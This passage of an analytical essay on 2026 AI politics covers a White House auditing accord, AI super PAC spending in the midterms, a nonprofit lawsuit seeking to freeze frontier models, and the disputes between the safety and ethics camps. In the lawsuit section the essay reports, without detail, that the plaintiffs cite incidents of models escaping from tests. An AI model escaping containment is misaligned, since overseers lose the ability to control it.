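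Deadlines make the accord easier to check, but they don't answer most of Wheeler's objection. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could comply by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it a narrow task. In the accord, OpenAI has agreed to something it resisted when state legislators wanted to make it compulsory, so it presumably objected to the compulsion or to who would write the terms.

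None of the December deadlines concerns discrimination, surveillance or jobs. Parts of the safety camp were dissatisfied too. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Supporters and opponents of regulation also fought through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums in US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), its backers mainly wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. The rival network, Public First, favours regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic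 in February 2026. Each network supported both Democrats and Republicans.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, about 42%, on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's bill on catastrophic risks from AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. He said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

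It is hard to tell whether voters were rejecting the candidate's position on AI, because Leading the Future's side ran advertisements about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration authorities. A group that opposes AI regulation but attacks a candidate over immigration probably doubts that its own cause would win votes.

By late October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races. A group that gives to candidates who are sure to win may gain their goodwill, but it can't claim to have changed the result. The Intercept also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

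Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, including the candidate they spent the most on in the general election, in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First had an obvious interest in saying so, and Republicans in general did badly that day. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer agreed that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures.

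Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots among their themes. Of these, only job losses are a central concern of the ethics camp, and none is about extinction. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

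The election gave the safety camp allies who dislike AI companies. Legislators who campaigned on electricity bills and child safety might well vote for audits of frontier models, but their support isn't assured, and some may prefer to spend the session on data centres.

### Company warnings in court

On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs were Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group. They argue under California's law against unfair business practices that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also say they have had to divert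 resources from other work. Organisations often make this claim to show that they have been injured and may sue.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As evidence of danger, they cite incidents in which models escaped from tests and quote the companies' leaders. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk said AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

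Consumer advocates have found a legal use for warnings that many ethics writers dismissed as advertising. If an executive exaggerates a product's danger to impress investors, a complaint against the company may quote the exaggeration. Lawsuits like this one make such advertising riskier, and companies might respond by improving their safety work or only by wording their public statements more carefully. An executive's estimate is still weak proof. Amodei's one-in-four estimate is an opinion about the world's future, and a judge would have to decide whether it is relevant to Anthropic's alleged unlawful conduct.

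Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes other lawsuits over present harms that seek remedies the safety camp supports. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, including guidance on self-harm. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI over similar injuries. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

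People are asking for the same things here, but the demands are only loosely connected. A chatbot that coaches a teenager towards self-harm is dangerous whether or not its successor can improve itself, and halting self-improvement wouldn't make the existing chatbot safer. The states may believe that both failures come from the same carelessness, or they may be asking for everything they can. By mid-November no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

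### Where safety and ethics groups still part

Open-weight models divide safety and ethics researchers more than most issues do. Many safety researchers oppose publishing the most capable models because users can train the safeguards out of a copy, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Many ethics researchers value publication because it lets outsiders inspect a model for bias without its maker's permission, and because a few companies would otherwise own all the most capable models. On this question, ethics researchers often agree with accelerationists. Yann LeCun of Meta was among those who signed Mozilla's October 2023 statement defending openness.

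The camps don't divide neatly over open models. Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, with David Gray Widder, argued in 2023 that open models do little by themselves to reduce the power of large companies, because those companies still own the computing power and the routes to customers. If that is right, an ethics group has less to lose from restrictions on open models than it might think. Narayanan and Kapoor, with other researchers, proposed in 2024 judging open models by how much danger they add beyond what a search engine or a closed model already makes possible. A safety researcher could accept this test and still oppose publishing a model that provided expert help with a bioweapon.

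Much of the safety camp wants companies to obtain a licence before they train or release a frontier model. Critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, argue that licensing invites regulatory capture and does little to stop anyone who ignores it. The ethics camp is open to prior approval. AI Now has called for companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, and has looked to drug regulation for lessons. The ethics and safety camps differ mostly over what applicants should have to prove. A licensing system that tested only for weapons and loss of control would let a discriminatory model through, and the government's approval might make that model harder to criticise.

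The safety and ethics camps disagree even more about whether to treat AI companies as allies. Some safety groups treat Anthropic as a partner because it endorsed SB 53, opposed the moratorium and pays for pro-regulation campaigning. Most ethics groups have no such ally among the leading developers and don't seem to want one, since they regard the companies' power as the problem. A safety group that campaigns with Anthropic's money gains much more influence, but it will find it awkward to demand that Anthropic stop developing AI. On this question, safety campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence are closer to the ethics groups than to the safety researchers inside the labs.

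Cooperation has been easiest on measures that restrained companies in general or protected the power to restrain them later. SB 1047 was narrower, and it lost the support of people who might have backed a bill that also covered discrimination. But covering discrimination would have brought other opponents, so Wiener wasn't necessarily wrong to leave it out.

### How typical these alliances are

All these cases are famous, and choosing famous cases makes unusual coalitions look common, because several became famous for their unlikely allies. Justen's guide, for example, opens with the puzzle of how Bannon and Warren came to support the same side. If Warren had agreed with Sanders, as she usually does, reporters would have had much less to write about.

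News coverage can misrepresent how often the safety and ethics camps ally over AI bills. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 such bills in 2025. If, for example, the camps allied on 20 of them, and reporters closely covered ten bills, including eight of those 20, the camps would appear allied on 80% of bills when the true rate was about 2%. Coverage could also understate the rate, since dozens of government purchasing bills may pass with both camps' support and get no coverage because nobody objects to them.

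To measure how common the alliances are, someone would have to take a random sample of bills and record which organisations testified for or against each one. This would still miss groups that couldn't afford to send anyone to the hearing, and it wouldn't distinguish organisations that stayed silent out of indifference from those that did so to avoid embarrassing an ally.
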